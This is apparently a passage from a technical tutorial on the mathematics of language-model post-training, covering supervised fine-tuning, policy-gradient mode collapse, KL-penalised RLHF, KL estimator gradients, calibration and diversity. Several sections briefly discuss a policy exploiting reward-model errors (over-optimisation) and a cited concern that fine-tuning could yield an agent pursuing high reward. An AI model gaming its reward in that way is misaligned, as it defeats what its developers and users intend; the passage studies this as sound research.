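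The identity is exact, and Wu and colleagues describe it as purely a theoretical lens. It holds for any objective of this kind, because the weight corrects for sampling from the model instead of the data. With many demonstrations per prompt, the implied reward of an answer becomes p(y)/π(y). This reward changes with the model, whereas a checker's verdict on an answer stays the same. When π = p, the implied reward is 1 for every answer, and a constant reward has zero gradient, so p remains the target.

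Wu and colleagues argue that the weight 1/π makes gradients too large when the model gives the demonstration a low probability, and that this hurts generalisation. That can't be quite right for the logits, because the gradient of π(y*) contains a factor of π(y*) that cancels the weight. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the demonstrated token's logit is therefore 1 − π(y*), which never exceeds 1.

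The proposed remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which is equivalent to maximising each token's probability instead of its logarithm. For a token with probability 0.01, this reduces the size of the gradient on its logit from 0.99 to 0.0099, so the model learns little from demonstrated tokens to which it assigns low probability.

DFT also has a different optimum. For single-token answers, it maximises Σ p(y) π(y), the average reward when each answer's reward is its frequency in the data. In the four-answer example, the best policy under DFT always gives A, as greedy decoding does.

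Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 15.92% before this training, 18.01% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.58% after DFT. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 31.24% to 36.62%, but DFT lowered it to 30.14%. This fits DFT's small steps on unlikely tokens, since a model is bound to assign low probability to the tokens of a fact it hasn't learned.

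The theory accounts for the gains less well than the paper suggests. The derivation concerns whole responses, but weighting the loss by whole-response probability left the mathematics score at 15.75%. Only the token-level version produced the large improvement. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to whole-response probabilities being so small that they leave almost no training signal.

### An optimum with no preferred distribution

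The model (0, 1, 0, 0) always answers B and gets a reward of 1. Every other distribution on B and C alone, such as (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), gets the same reward. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that many distributions get the maximum reward whenever a checker accepts more than one output. The objective has the same value for all of them, so it does not favour a varied distribution over one that repeats a single answer.

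Reward alone therefore sets no target distribution, so training has no divergence to a target to minimise. Every policy that maximises reward has infinite forward KL from p, because it never produces A or D. The divergence grows slowly as the model approaches such a policy. A model that is correct 99.9% of the time has a forward KL of at least 2.76 nats from p, however it divides its answers between B and C.

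### Why B takes all the probability

Although the objective has no preference among the optima, gradient ascent from p always ends at the same one. B and C both have the advantage 1 − J, so with very small steps their logits grow at the rates

dz_B/dt = π(B) (1 − J) and dz_C/dt = π(C) (1 − J)

Dividing the first by the second gives dz_B/dz_C = exp(z_B − z_C), which rearranges to exp(−z_B) dz_B = exp(−z_C) dz_C. Integrating both sides shows that exp(−z_C) − exp(−z_B) stays constant throughout training. If we take log p as the starting logits, the constant is 1/0.20 − 1/0.30 = 1.67.

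Since exp(−z_B) is positive, exp(−z_C) must stay above 1.67, which keeps z_C below log 0.6, or −0.51. Because z_C begins at −1.61, it can rise by at most 1.10 however long training lasts. The components of the gradient add up to zero, so the sum of the four logits stays constant. As the accuracy approaches 1, the logits of A and D fall without limit. Since z_C is capped, z_B must rise without limit to keep the sum constant, and the ratio of C's probability to B's goes to zero.

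| Steps of size 1 | B | C | Ratio of B to C | Correct | Entropy (nats) | Forward KL from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.5 | 0.500 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.351 | 0.223 | 1.6 | 0.574 | 1.29 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.250 | 2.5 | 0.888 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.908 | 0.084 | 11 | 0.992 | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.981 | 0.018 | 53 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 3.5 |

C gains probability at first, while A and D lose it. After about ten steps the wrong answers have little probability left to lose, and B's further gains come mainly from C. Most of the loss of variety therefore comes after accuracy has nearly levelled off, so stopping early would avoid much of it.

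In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same dynamics for any number of outcomes. They show that the log-ratio of the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate π(i)A(i) − π(j)A(j), where A is the advantage. When two outcomes have equal rewards, the more probable one therefore becomes even more probable relative to the other. They call this mode collapse, here meaning that probability concentrates on a few of the equally good outcomes.

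Two of their claims go further than the theorem. They say the ratio grows exponentially, but that would require the advantage to stay roughly constant. With a reward of 1 or 0, the advantage shrinks as accuracy rises, and in the example a tenfold increase in steps multiplies the ratio by only about five. They also say the result doesn't depend on entropy bonuses or KL penalties, but the proof covers only the pure expected reward. Either one adds its own term to the gradient and can move the optimum.

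An exact tie between B and C would also persist under exact gradients, since the constant would be zero. Sinha and colleagues note that with sampled gradients, chance soon breaks the tie. Chance can also reverse a small initial lead, so a real run might settle on C.

This is consistent with earlier convergence theory. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) reviews proofs that exact softmax policy gradient reaches the maximum reward, with the gap after t steps shrinking in proportion to 1/t. The error implied by the table shrinks at roughly that rate, from 0.008 at 100 steps to 0.0007 at 1,000. When several actions are equally good, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) analyses their total probability and leaves open how it is divided among them.

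In a language model, prompts and tokens also share parameters, whereas the four logits can each change independently. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example with shared features in which policy gradient isn't guaranteed to find the best action.

### Multiplicative updates keep the ratio

Another update rule reaches a different optimum of the same objective. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(η r(y)), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. B and C have equal rewards, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at three to two. With η = 1, the first step from p gives (0.215, 0.439, 0.292, 0.054). Repeated steps converge to (0, 0.60, 0.40, 0), the filtered model.

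This rule adds η times the advantage to each answer's logit, without the factor π(y). It is the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes instead of how much the logits change. Here it reaches 99.9% accuracy in seven steps of size 1, while ordinary gradient ascent takes hundreds. The outcome for B and C depends on the algorithm as well as the reward.

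### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues remove the factor π(y) in another way. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of that outcome and treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. The average step in the logit of i is then

r(i) − π(i) Σ r(k)

At p, this gives (−0.8, +0.4, +0.6, −0.2), so C now rises faster than B. The steps stop when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so the final distribution in the example is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The variety in outcomes comes from the reward alone, and the model no longer reflects that B was more common than C in the data.

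Apart from a constant factor, that step is the supervised gradient with the reward-proportional distribution replacing p. Inverse probability scaling therefore minimises forward KL to a target built from the reward, using the model's own samples. It also restores the weight 1/π that Wu and colleagues removed from supervised fine-tuning. This weight improves coverage by emphasising what is unlikely under the model, whereas their DFT gains accuracy by following what is already likely.

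Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles whose many valid answers can all be listed. They trained Gemma-3 4B with GRPO and with their modified version, using a KL penalty in both cases, and measured the share of valid answers that repeated sampling recovered. They averaged the results over five seeds.

| Task | GRPO (%) | GRPO with inverse scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
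| Causal graphs consistent with given interventions | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures consistent with a view from above | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean expressions consistent with given outputs | 9.5 | 60.7 |

The 43.9% comes from the best of fifteen combinations of group size and scaling limit. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, all above GRPO. The method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in the group, so it needs outcomes that repeat. If every response in a group is different, as with essays, each has the same estimated probability and the scaling has no effect. In a mathematics problem with one correct result, the method can't distinguish two routes to that result unless someone defines them as separate outcomes.

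### Entropy and reward

In the table above, entropy rises slightly at the first step, because the answer losing most probability is the most common one, and then falls as the reward rises. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied this relation in language models. As *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports, they fitted it with the formula

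R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is the model's performance, H is its entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. The formula implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when it has no entropy left. On this account, training exchanges entropy for performance and stops improving once the entropy runs out.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and finds that it also depends on how diverse the training data are. When entropy fell further, the model was also worse calibrated, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy less well.

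A fall in entropy is partly learning, however. If a model drops A and D and keeps B and C at three to two, its entropy falls from 1.280 to 0.673 nats. Only a fall below 0.673 reduces the variety of its correct responses. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) makes this distinction exact by splitting the entropy of whole responses into uncertainty about success, variety among successful responses and variety among failed ones.

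Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained under six objectives, showed no stable relation between entropy and accuracy across the objectives. One objective drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71.0% of the competition problems in MATH500. Training reduced the number of distinct solution strategies in every model for which that measure could be reported. Each experiment used only one seed, but the results suggest that a curve like Cui and colleagues' is better for describing the course of training under a given method than for ranking different methods.

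### One attempt and many attempts

If training mostly moves probability among answers the model could already give, it should help more with one attempt than with many. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

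In a controlled run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, using eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. On 821 held-out problems from the same source, it scored as follows:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

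The gain at one attempt is far larger than the drop at 256. Three of the six algorithms they compared still scored slightly above the base model on the held-out problems at 256 attempts.

Some of the base model's late successes could be lucky guesses with faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved a little but still did worse than the base model, so lower entropy does not fully explain the narrowing.

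A model that collapses from giving B and C to always giving B still solves the problem, so the collapse can't explain the loss of coverage on its own. Coverage falls when different problems need different answers and the model treats them alike. Suppose B is right for 70% of a set of problems and C for the other 30%, and the model can't tell which problems need which answer. Always giving B maximises the average reward at 0.70. A model that gives B and C equally often averages 0.50 with one attempt per problem, but it solves almost every problem within ten attempts.

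Yue and colleagues conclude that current training stays within the base model's abilities. On the 30-problem AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K. Under greedy decoding, the model solved 29 problems after training that it had got wrong before, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

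Longer training may change these results. In the same paper, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 0.300 to 0.408 when a run continued for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reports that after more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks, its model beat the base model over a wide range of attempt counts, including on tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. ProRL used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model, so it doesn't show what training on reward alone would have achieved.

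The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because whether the base model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, a test with 256 samples will find a correct solution only 2.5% of the time, and raising that chance to 0.5 would look like a new ability. But fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight samples would contain a correct solution. The policy gradient can't directly reinforce a correct solution until the model samples one, so the model needs either very long training or help from what it learns on easier problems.

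## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Training on reward alone has no target distribution, and an optimal policy may always give the same answer. The usual remedy is a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model π0. The penalised objective has exactly one optimum, which generally differs from both the data distribution and the reference model. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most systems trained on human preferences use such a penalty.

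### A reward learned from comparisons

Because nobody can write an automatic checker for tone or helpfulness, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its reward on human judgments. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm updates the language model to raise its scores.

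The standard reward model gives each response a number and assumes that the difference between two numbers determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y1) − r(y2))))

A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% preference for the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 0 to an even split. Training the reward model maximises the likelihood of people's judgments, which minimises a forward KL from the distribution of human choices to the model's predictions. These judgments are noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only 72% of the time.

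Direct preference optimisation fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage.

### The tilted distribution

The penalised objective is

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π || π0)

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Writing out the divergence and taking −β outside the sum gives

J_β(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

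This resembles a KL divergence, except that π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to 1. Its sum is Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), and dividing by Z turns it into a probability distribution, the tilted distribution:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting it into the objective gives

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to π*. A policy that can represent any distribution reaches the optimum only by matching π* exactly.

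Adding the same number to every reward multiplies exp(r(y)/β) and Z by the same factor, so π* does not change. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, but those differences are enough to determine π*.

In the four-answer example, the checker gives a reward of 1 to B and C and 0 to A and D. Setting β = 0.5 therefore multiplies the weight of each correct answer by exp(2) = 7.39. Z is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 7.39 = 4.19, and dividing the weights by Z gives (0.095, 0.528, 0.352, 0.024). B and C keep their old ratio of three to two, and A and D keep theirs of four to one.

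| β | Optimum (A, B, C, D) | Correct | Reverse KL to π0 | Forward KL from p | Perplexity on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no reward | (0.400, 0.300, 0.200, 0.100) | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 3.60 |
| 1 | (0.215, 0.439, 0.292, 0.054) | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 4.06 |
| 0.5 | (0.095, 0.528, 0.352, 0.024) | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.434 | 5.55 |
| 0.1 | (0.00004, 0.600, 0.400, 0.00001) | 0.99995 | 0.693 | 4.31 | 267 |

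Training code often subtracts β log(π(y)/π0(y)) from the reward of each sampled answer. At the optimum for β = 0.5, this penalised reward is 0.717 for all four answers. The checker gives the wrong answers a reward of 0, but they are rarer than under π0, so the penalty term raises their penalised reward to 0.717. Because the penalised rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and training no longer changes the policy.

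### Why the optimum is not the data distribution

The identity for J_β also measures the gap between the reference model and the target. Setting π = π0 makes the penalty zero, leaving only the average reward on the left. Rearranging gives

KL(π0 || π*) = log Z − (1/β) Σ π0(y) r(y)

The first term is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β), and the second is the average of r/β. By Jensen's inequality, the first is larger unless r is constant across all the answers π0 can produce. A reward that varies across those answers therefore moves the optimum away from π0.

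Since π0 equals p in the example, this gap is also the forward KL from the data. For β = 0.5 it is 1.434 − 1 = 0.434 nats. Perplexity on fresh demonstrations therefore rises from 3.60 to 5.55, which would count as worse performance in a supervised evaluation, even though accuracy rises from 50% to 88%.

As β shrinks in the table, the forward KL from the data grows roughly as 0.5/β, but the reverse KL to π0 never exceeds log 2 = 0.693, because a policy can become perfectly accurate by dropping half of the reference model's probability. Developers usually monitor the reverse KL during training, but a modest and stable value is no evidence that the policy still predicts the data well.

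When π0 is an imperfect fit, the reward can also bring the model closer to the data. The general formula is

KL(p || π*) = KL(p || π0) + log Z − (1/β) Σ p(y) r(y)

Suppose the demonstrators are right 90% of the time, with p = (0.05, 0.55, 0.35, 0.05), but the reference model is still (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10). With β = 0.5, the forward KL from the data then falls from 0.391 to 0.024 nats during training. The reward helps because the demonstrators earn more of it than the reference model does. The proof rules out an optimum equal to π0, but not one near a better source of data.

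### How β limits the damage from a bad reward

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and recounts an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

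The effect of β can be calculated from the tilted distribution. Suppose the reference model produces a particular gibberish response once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 2 where correct answers get 1. With β = 0.5, the gibberish makes up 0.13% of the optimal policy's output. With β = 0.1, it makes up 81%. The reward model's error is the same in both cases, but the weaker penalty lets it outweigh the low probability that the reference model assigns to the gibberish. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward.

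### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as the result of Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, with Z as the normalising constant. In the example, the prior odds of a correct answer are even. With β = 0.5, the evidence favours correct answers by 7.39 to 1, so the posterior probability of a correct answer is 7.39/8.39, or 0.881.

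For a more literal reading, they take rewards that are never positive and treat exp(r(y)) as the probability that a response is acceptable. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then with β = 1 the tilted distribution is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A perfect checker would assign log-probability 0 to acceptable responses and minus infinity to the rest, and conditioning on its output gives exactly the filtered model. Rewards of 1 and 0 with a positive β give a weaker update, as if the checker could make errors.

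The reinforcement learning objective then appears as a lower bound. With β = 1, the log-probability that a response from the prior is acceptable is log Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)). If we multiply and divide each term by π(y) and apply Jensen's inequality, this is at least

Σ π(y) r(y) − KL(π || π0)

Changing the policy π to raise the bound is variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior that is hard to sample from directly. The gap between the bound and the quantity it bounds is KL(π || π*), so the bound is tight when π equals the posterior π*.

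This view helps developers distinguish between choosing a bad target, for example because the reward model is wrong, and approximating a good one badly. It relates training to methods that sample from the posterior without changing the model, such as discarding unacceptable samples and drawing new ones. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, also describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, in which developers specify a target distribution and train the model towards it.

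Korbak and colleagues also conclude that KL minimisation, rather than reward maximisation, seems to account for the success of the penalised objective. They argue that reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation makes language models degenerate. Divergence minimisation, they argue, works well on its own, as in Generative Distributional Control, which minimises forward KL to a target and, they report, gets comparable results.

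This argument is persuasive about the optimum, where nothing in the reward alone keeps a model varied or fluent. It is less persuasive about the reward, which is what makes π* differ from π0. If the reward were constant, minimising the divergence to the target would leave the reference model unchanged. The claim that training without a penalty leads to degeneration has also weakened since 2022. Yue and colleagues' model solved far more problems at the first attempt after training without a penalty, though it solved somewhat fewer when given many attempts. A strict checker and a limited training run may be enough to avoid the collapse that earlier researchers saw in translation, summarisation and dialogue.

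Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, as Bai and colleagues had found, the average reward during RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of KL(π || π0). The tilted distributions follow this pattern when the tilt is small, because the gain in reward is then close to the standard deviation of the reward under π0 times √(2 KL). In the example, the gain divided by √KL is 0.69 at β = 1 and still 0.60 at β = 0.1. These results apply to the best policy for each size of penalty and do not explain why a policy in the middle of training should follow the same curve.

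### Does real training reach the posterior?

The Bayesian reading matters for safety if a fine-tuned model still predicts text, but conditioned on something. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis in *Conditioning Predictive Models* and judge it "plausible, but uncertain". They worry that fine-tuning might instead produce an agent that pursues high reward. During pretraining, a model learns to predict people with goals, and further training might lead it to use the same machinery to choose its own output.

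The identity for J_β cannot settle this, because it describes only the policy's output on the training prompts, not how the network computes it. Two networks could match π* equally well on those prompts and behave differently on others. Hubinger and colleagues think a KL penalty, or mixing pretraining text into the training, should help by forcing the model to remain capable of general prediction.

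They also doubt that the mathematical result carries over to practice, where training stops before convergence and often limits the divergence in other ways. Some developers stop training once KL(π || π0) reaches a threshold, and the PPO algorithm limits each step separately. Hubinger and colleagues don't believe the formal result holds for such implicit penalties. They cite Gao and colleagues' 2022 study of over-optimisation, in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at the same KL but not the true reward. They infer from this that the choice between explicit and implicit penalties may matter little.

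Early stopping can be exactly equivalent to a KL penalty, depending on the algorithm. With the multiplicative update from the previous section, two steps of size 1 from π0 multiply each correct answer's weight by exp(2), which gives the tilted distribution for β = 0.5. Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits changes the ratio of B to C, so no stopping time gives a tilted distribution.

It can also be hard to tell which condition a reward imposes. Rewarding pictures that contain a cat corresponds to conditioning on the picture containing a cat. But rewarding responses that raters find helpful might correspond to conditioning on a helpful author or on one who only wants approval, since both fit the training data. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using the logarithm of an estimated probability as the reward, because the Bayesian formula requires it, or at least keeping the reward bounded. If rewards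 lie between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

Their most direct evidence against the ideal picture is mode collapse, in which a model settles on one high-reward way of responding and discards others that the posterior would keep. They describe this as well known but do not measure it.

### The penalty that the code computes

There are too many possible responses to calculate KL(π || π0) exactly, so training estimates it from samples. John Schulman described three estimators that are now common, usually called k1, k2 and k3. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT used k1, and DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used k3. In the table, "usual" means the penalty KL(π || π0) and "swapped" means KL(π0 || π).

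| Estimator | Value for a sampled answer | Average over samples from π | What it minimises when differentiated as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(π/π0) | exactly the usual KL | nothing |
| k2 | ½ (log(π/π0))² | close to the usual KL when π is near π0 | the usual KL |
| k3 | π0/π − 1 + log(π/π0) | exactly the usual KL | the swapped KL |

At the optimum for β = 0.5, k1 is −1.43 for a wrong answer and 0.57 for a correct one, while k3 is 1.76 and 0.13. Both average 0.328 nats, but k3 is never negative and here varies less from sample to sample, which is why people prefer it.

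However, an estimator that is right on average can still have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain that the average depends on the policy in two ways. A change in the policy changes the estimate for each sample, and it also changes which samples appear. Automatic differentiation of a loss picks up only the first effect:

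∇ E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

For k1, ∇k is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Code that differentiates k1 as a loss therefore adds noise and no penalty. For k3 the gradient is

∇k3 = −(π0/π) ∇log π + ∇log π

The second term again averages to zero. Averaging the first over samples from π cancels the division by π and leaves −Σ π0(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π0 || π). This is the supervised fine-tuning gradient for demonstrations drawn from π0, although the samples come from the policy. (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse"; it is the forward KL when π0 is the target.)

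GRPO as usually implemented differentiates k3 in this way, so with fresh samples its penalty is not the one in the formula. The average step in the logit of each answer shows where it stops. The reward contributes π(y)(r(y) − J), where J is the current average reward, and the penalty contributes β(π0(y) − π(y)). Setting their sum to zero gives

π(y) = β π0(y) / (β + J − r(y))

This agrees with the formula that Tang and Munos give, βπ0(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with β = 0.5, λ is 1.309 and the optimum is (0.153, 0.485, 0.324, 0.038). It is less accurate than the tilted distribution and closer to the data. The difference grows as the penalty weakens:

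| β | Correct, tilted distribution | Correct, k3 as a loss | Forward KL from p, tilted distribution | Forward KL from p, k3 as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.707 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.434 | 0.241 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.952 | 4.31 | 0.855 |

With β = 0.1, about one answer in 22,000 is wrong under the intended penalty, compared with one in 21 under the k3 loss. Forward KL penalises the policy heavily for nearly eliminating any answer that π0 produces, even one the checker rejects. In Tang and Munos's simulations with 100 possible answers, the policy converged to the distribution given by their formula rather than to the tilted distribution.

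For language models, the code normally applies k3 to each token. The divergence at each position then compares the next-token distributions in the forward direction, but the preceding text comes from the policy, whereas a forward KL over whole responses would need text from π0. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting update is not the gradient of any known divergence between whole responses. The update also leaves out how the choice of a token affects the penalty on later ones. The four-answer optimum is therefore exact only when each answer is treated as a single item.

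### Does the wrong gradient matter?

When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, the k3 loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL. They suggest this is because the policy stayed close to π0, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the starting divergence was large. The correct gradient reduced the reverse KL, but the k3 loss barely reduced it.

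Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 both as a loss and as part of the reward. In the second arrangement the code treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts it from the reward. For k1 this gives the correct gradient, because the effect it leaves out averages to zero. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with several values of β:

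- k1 in the reward trained stably.
- k1 as a loss became unstable at several values of β, although on average it should act like no penalty at all.
- k3 in the reward caused a partial or complete collapse at every value.
- k3 as a loss, the GRPO arrangement, trained stably.

Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the high bias and variance of the gradient. Because of the bias, putting k3 in the reward minimises KL(π || π0) − KL(π0 || π) when each answer is treated as a single item. The subtracted term has no upper limit, so a policy can keep lowering this objective indefinitely by driving the probability of some answer towards zero. When π is close to π0, the two terms almost cancel, so there is hardly any penalty.

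Of the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's scores were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences, so the advantage is not specific to unfamiliar subjects.

These comparisons hold β fixed, but the same β does not make the two penalties equally strong. In the example, the k3 loss always keeps the policy closer to π0 than k1 does at the same β, and Shah and colleagues found that weaker penalties gave better performance. Part of k1's advantage may therefore come from its weaker effective penalty. Tang and Munos found little difference between the methods at equal KL, which supports this reading, although their penalties were much weaker.

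An implementation can easily correct the biased gradient by putting k1 in the reward or using k2 as a loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps k3 but multiplies it by a probability ratio that always equals 1 yet has a gradient, which restores the missing term. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), nearly every GRPO implementation still has the biased gradient.

All of this assumes that responses are sampled from the current policy. Large training runs often learn from responses generated by an earlier version of the policy, and in that case none of the four arrangements gives the correct gradient for whole responses. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss could still stabilise such runs when training without a penalty failed.

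### InstructGPT's added likelihood term

OpenAI's InstructGPT deliberately combined both directions of KL. Its developers found that RLHF made the model worse on public language benchmarks. Lambert describes their remedy, which was to add the log-likelihood of pretraining text to the penalised reward:

J_β(π) + γ E[log π(x)]

where x is a document from the pretraining data and γ is a weight. Ouyang and colleagues called this version PPO-ptx. Maximising the added term minimises the forward KL from the pretraining distribution, so the model trains towards the tilted distribution on its own responses and towards real text on documents.

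If the extra text consisted of answers to the example prompt drawn from p, the optimum for β = γ = 0.5 would be about (0.226, 0.430, 0.287, 0.057). Accuracy would fall from 0.881 to 0.717, and the forward KL from the data would fall from 0.434 to 0.104 nats. The added term would contribute γ(p − π) to the average step in the logits, the same form as the contribution from GRPO's k3 penalty. GRPO gets this contribution by reweighting the policy's own samples rather than by training on documents as InstructGPT did.

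In real training the conflict is less direct, because most of the documents are not answers to the prompts used for reinforcement learning. The two terms interact through shared parameters, and a large enough network might satisfy both. We need the experiments on forgetting to judge how well a KL penalty prevents it without these added documents.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared calibration before and after post-training on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large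 Reasoning Models* links falling entropy during reinforcement learning to worse calibration.

The tilted distribution predicts overconfidence whenever a model can't distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. Suppose that in a group of similar questions the first of two options is correct 70% of the time, and the model can't distinguish the questions from one another. A calibrated model gives the first option a probability of 0.70. The first option's average reward is 0.7 and the second's is 0.3, so training multiplies the first option's odds by exp(0.4/β). Its optimal probability rises to 0.84 with β = 0.5 and to 0.99 with β = 0.1, although it is still correct only 70% of the time.

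Supervised training on the correct options would leave the probability at 0.70, since forward KL is smallest when the model matches the frequencies. Under reinforcement learning, the expected reward rises as the model chooses the likelier option more often, with no credit for honest uncertainty. But much of the damage may be reversible. With β = 0.1, applying a temperature of 5 to the trained model brings 0.99 back to 0.73. An option that is right 90% of the time would come back to 0.88, so a single temperature corrects most of the error, though not exactly for every question.

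### Diversity

Supervised fine-tuning can itself sharply reduce the diversity of a model's outputs, so the effect of reinforcement learning is better measured against the supervised model than against the pretrained model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, and found that RLHF substantially reduced output diversity but generalised better to unfamiliar inputs.

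Some variety is lost even at the objective's optimum. With β = 0.5, the example's entropy falls from 1.280 to 1.018 nats because wrong answers become rarer, but the split between the two correct answers does not change. If a real model loses variety among answers that deserve equal rewards, one explanation, suggested by Hubinger and colleagues, is that training has not reached the tilted distribution.

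The other explanation is that the rewards were never equal. A learned reward model almost never gives two good responses the same score, and a small β magnifies the difference. If the model scores B at 1.0 and C at 0.9, the ratio of B to C at the optimum is 1.8 with β = 0.5, 4.1 with β = 0.1 and 223 with β = 0.02. If a policy almost never produces C, the optimisation may have failed or the policy may fit its target accurately, and we can't tell which from its samples alone.

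## Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without sampling from it during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and showed that, under ideal conditions, its optimum is the same tilted distribution as that of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

### The Bradley–Terry model

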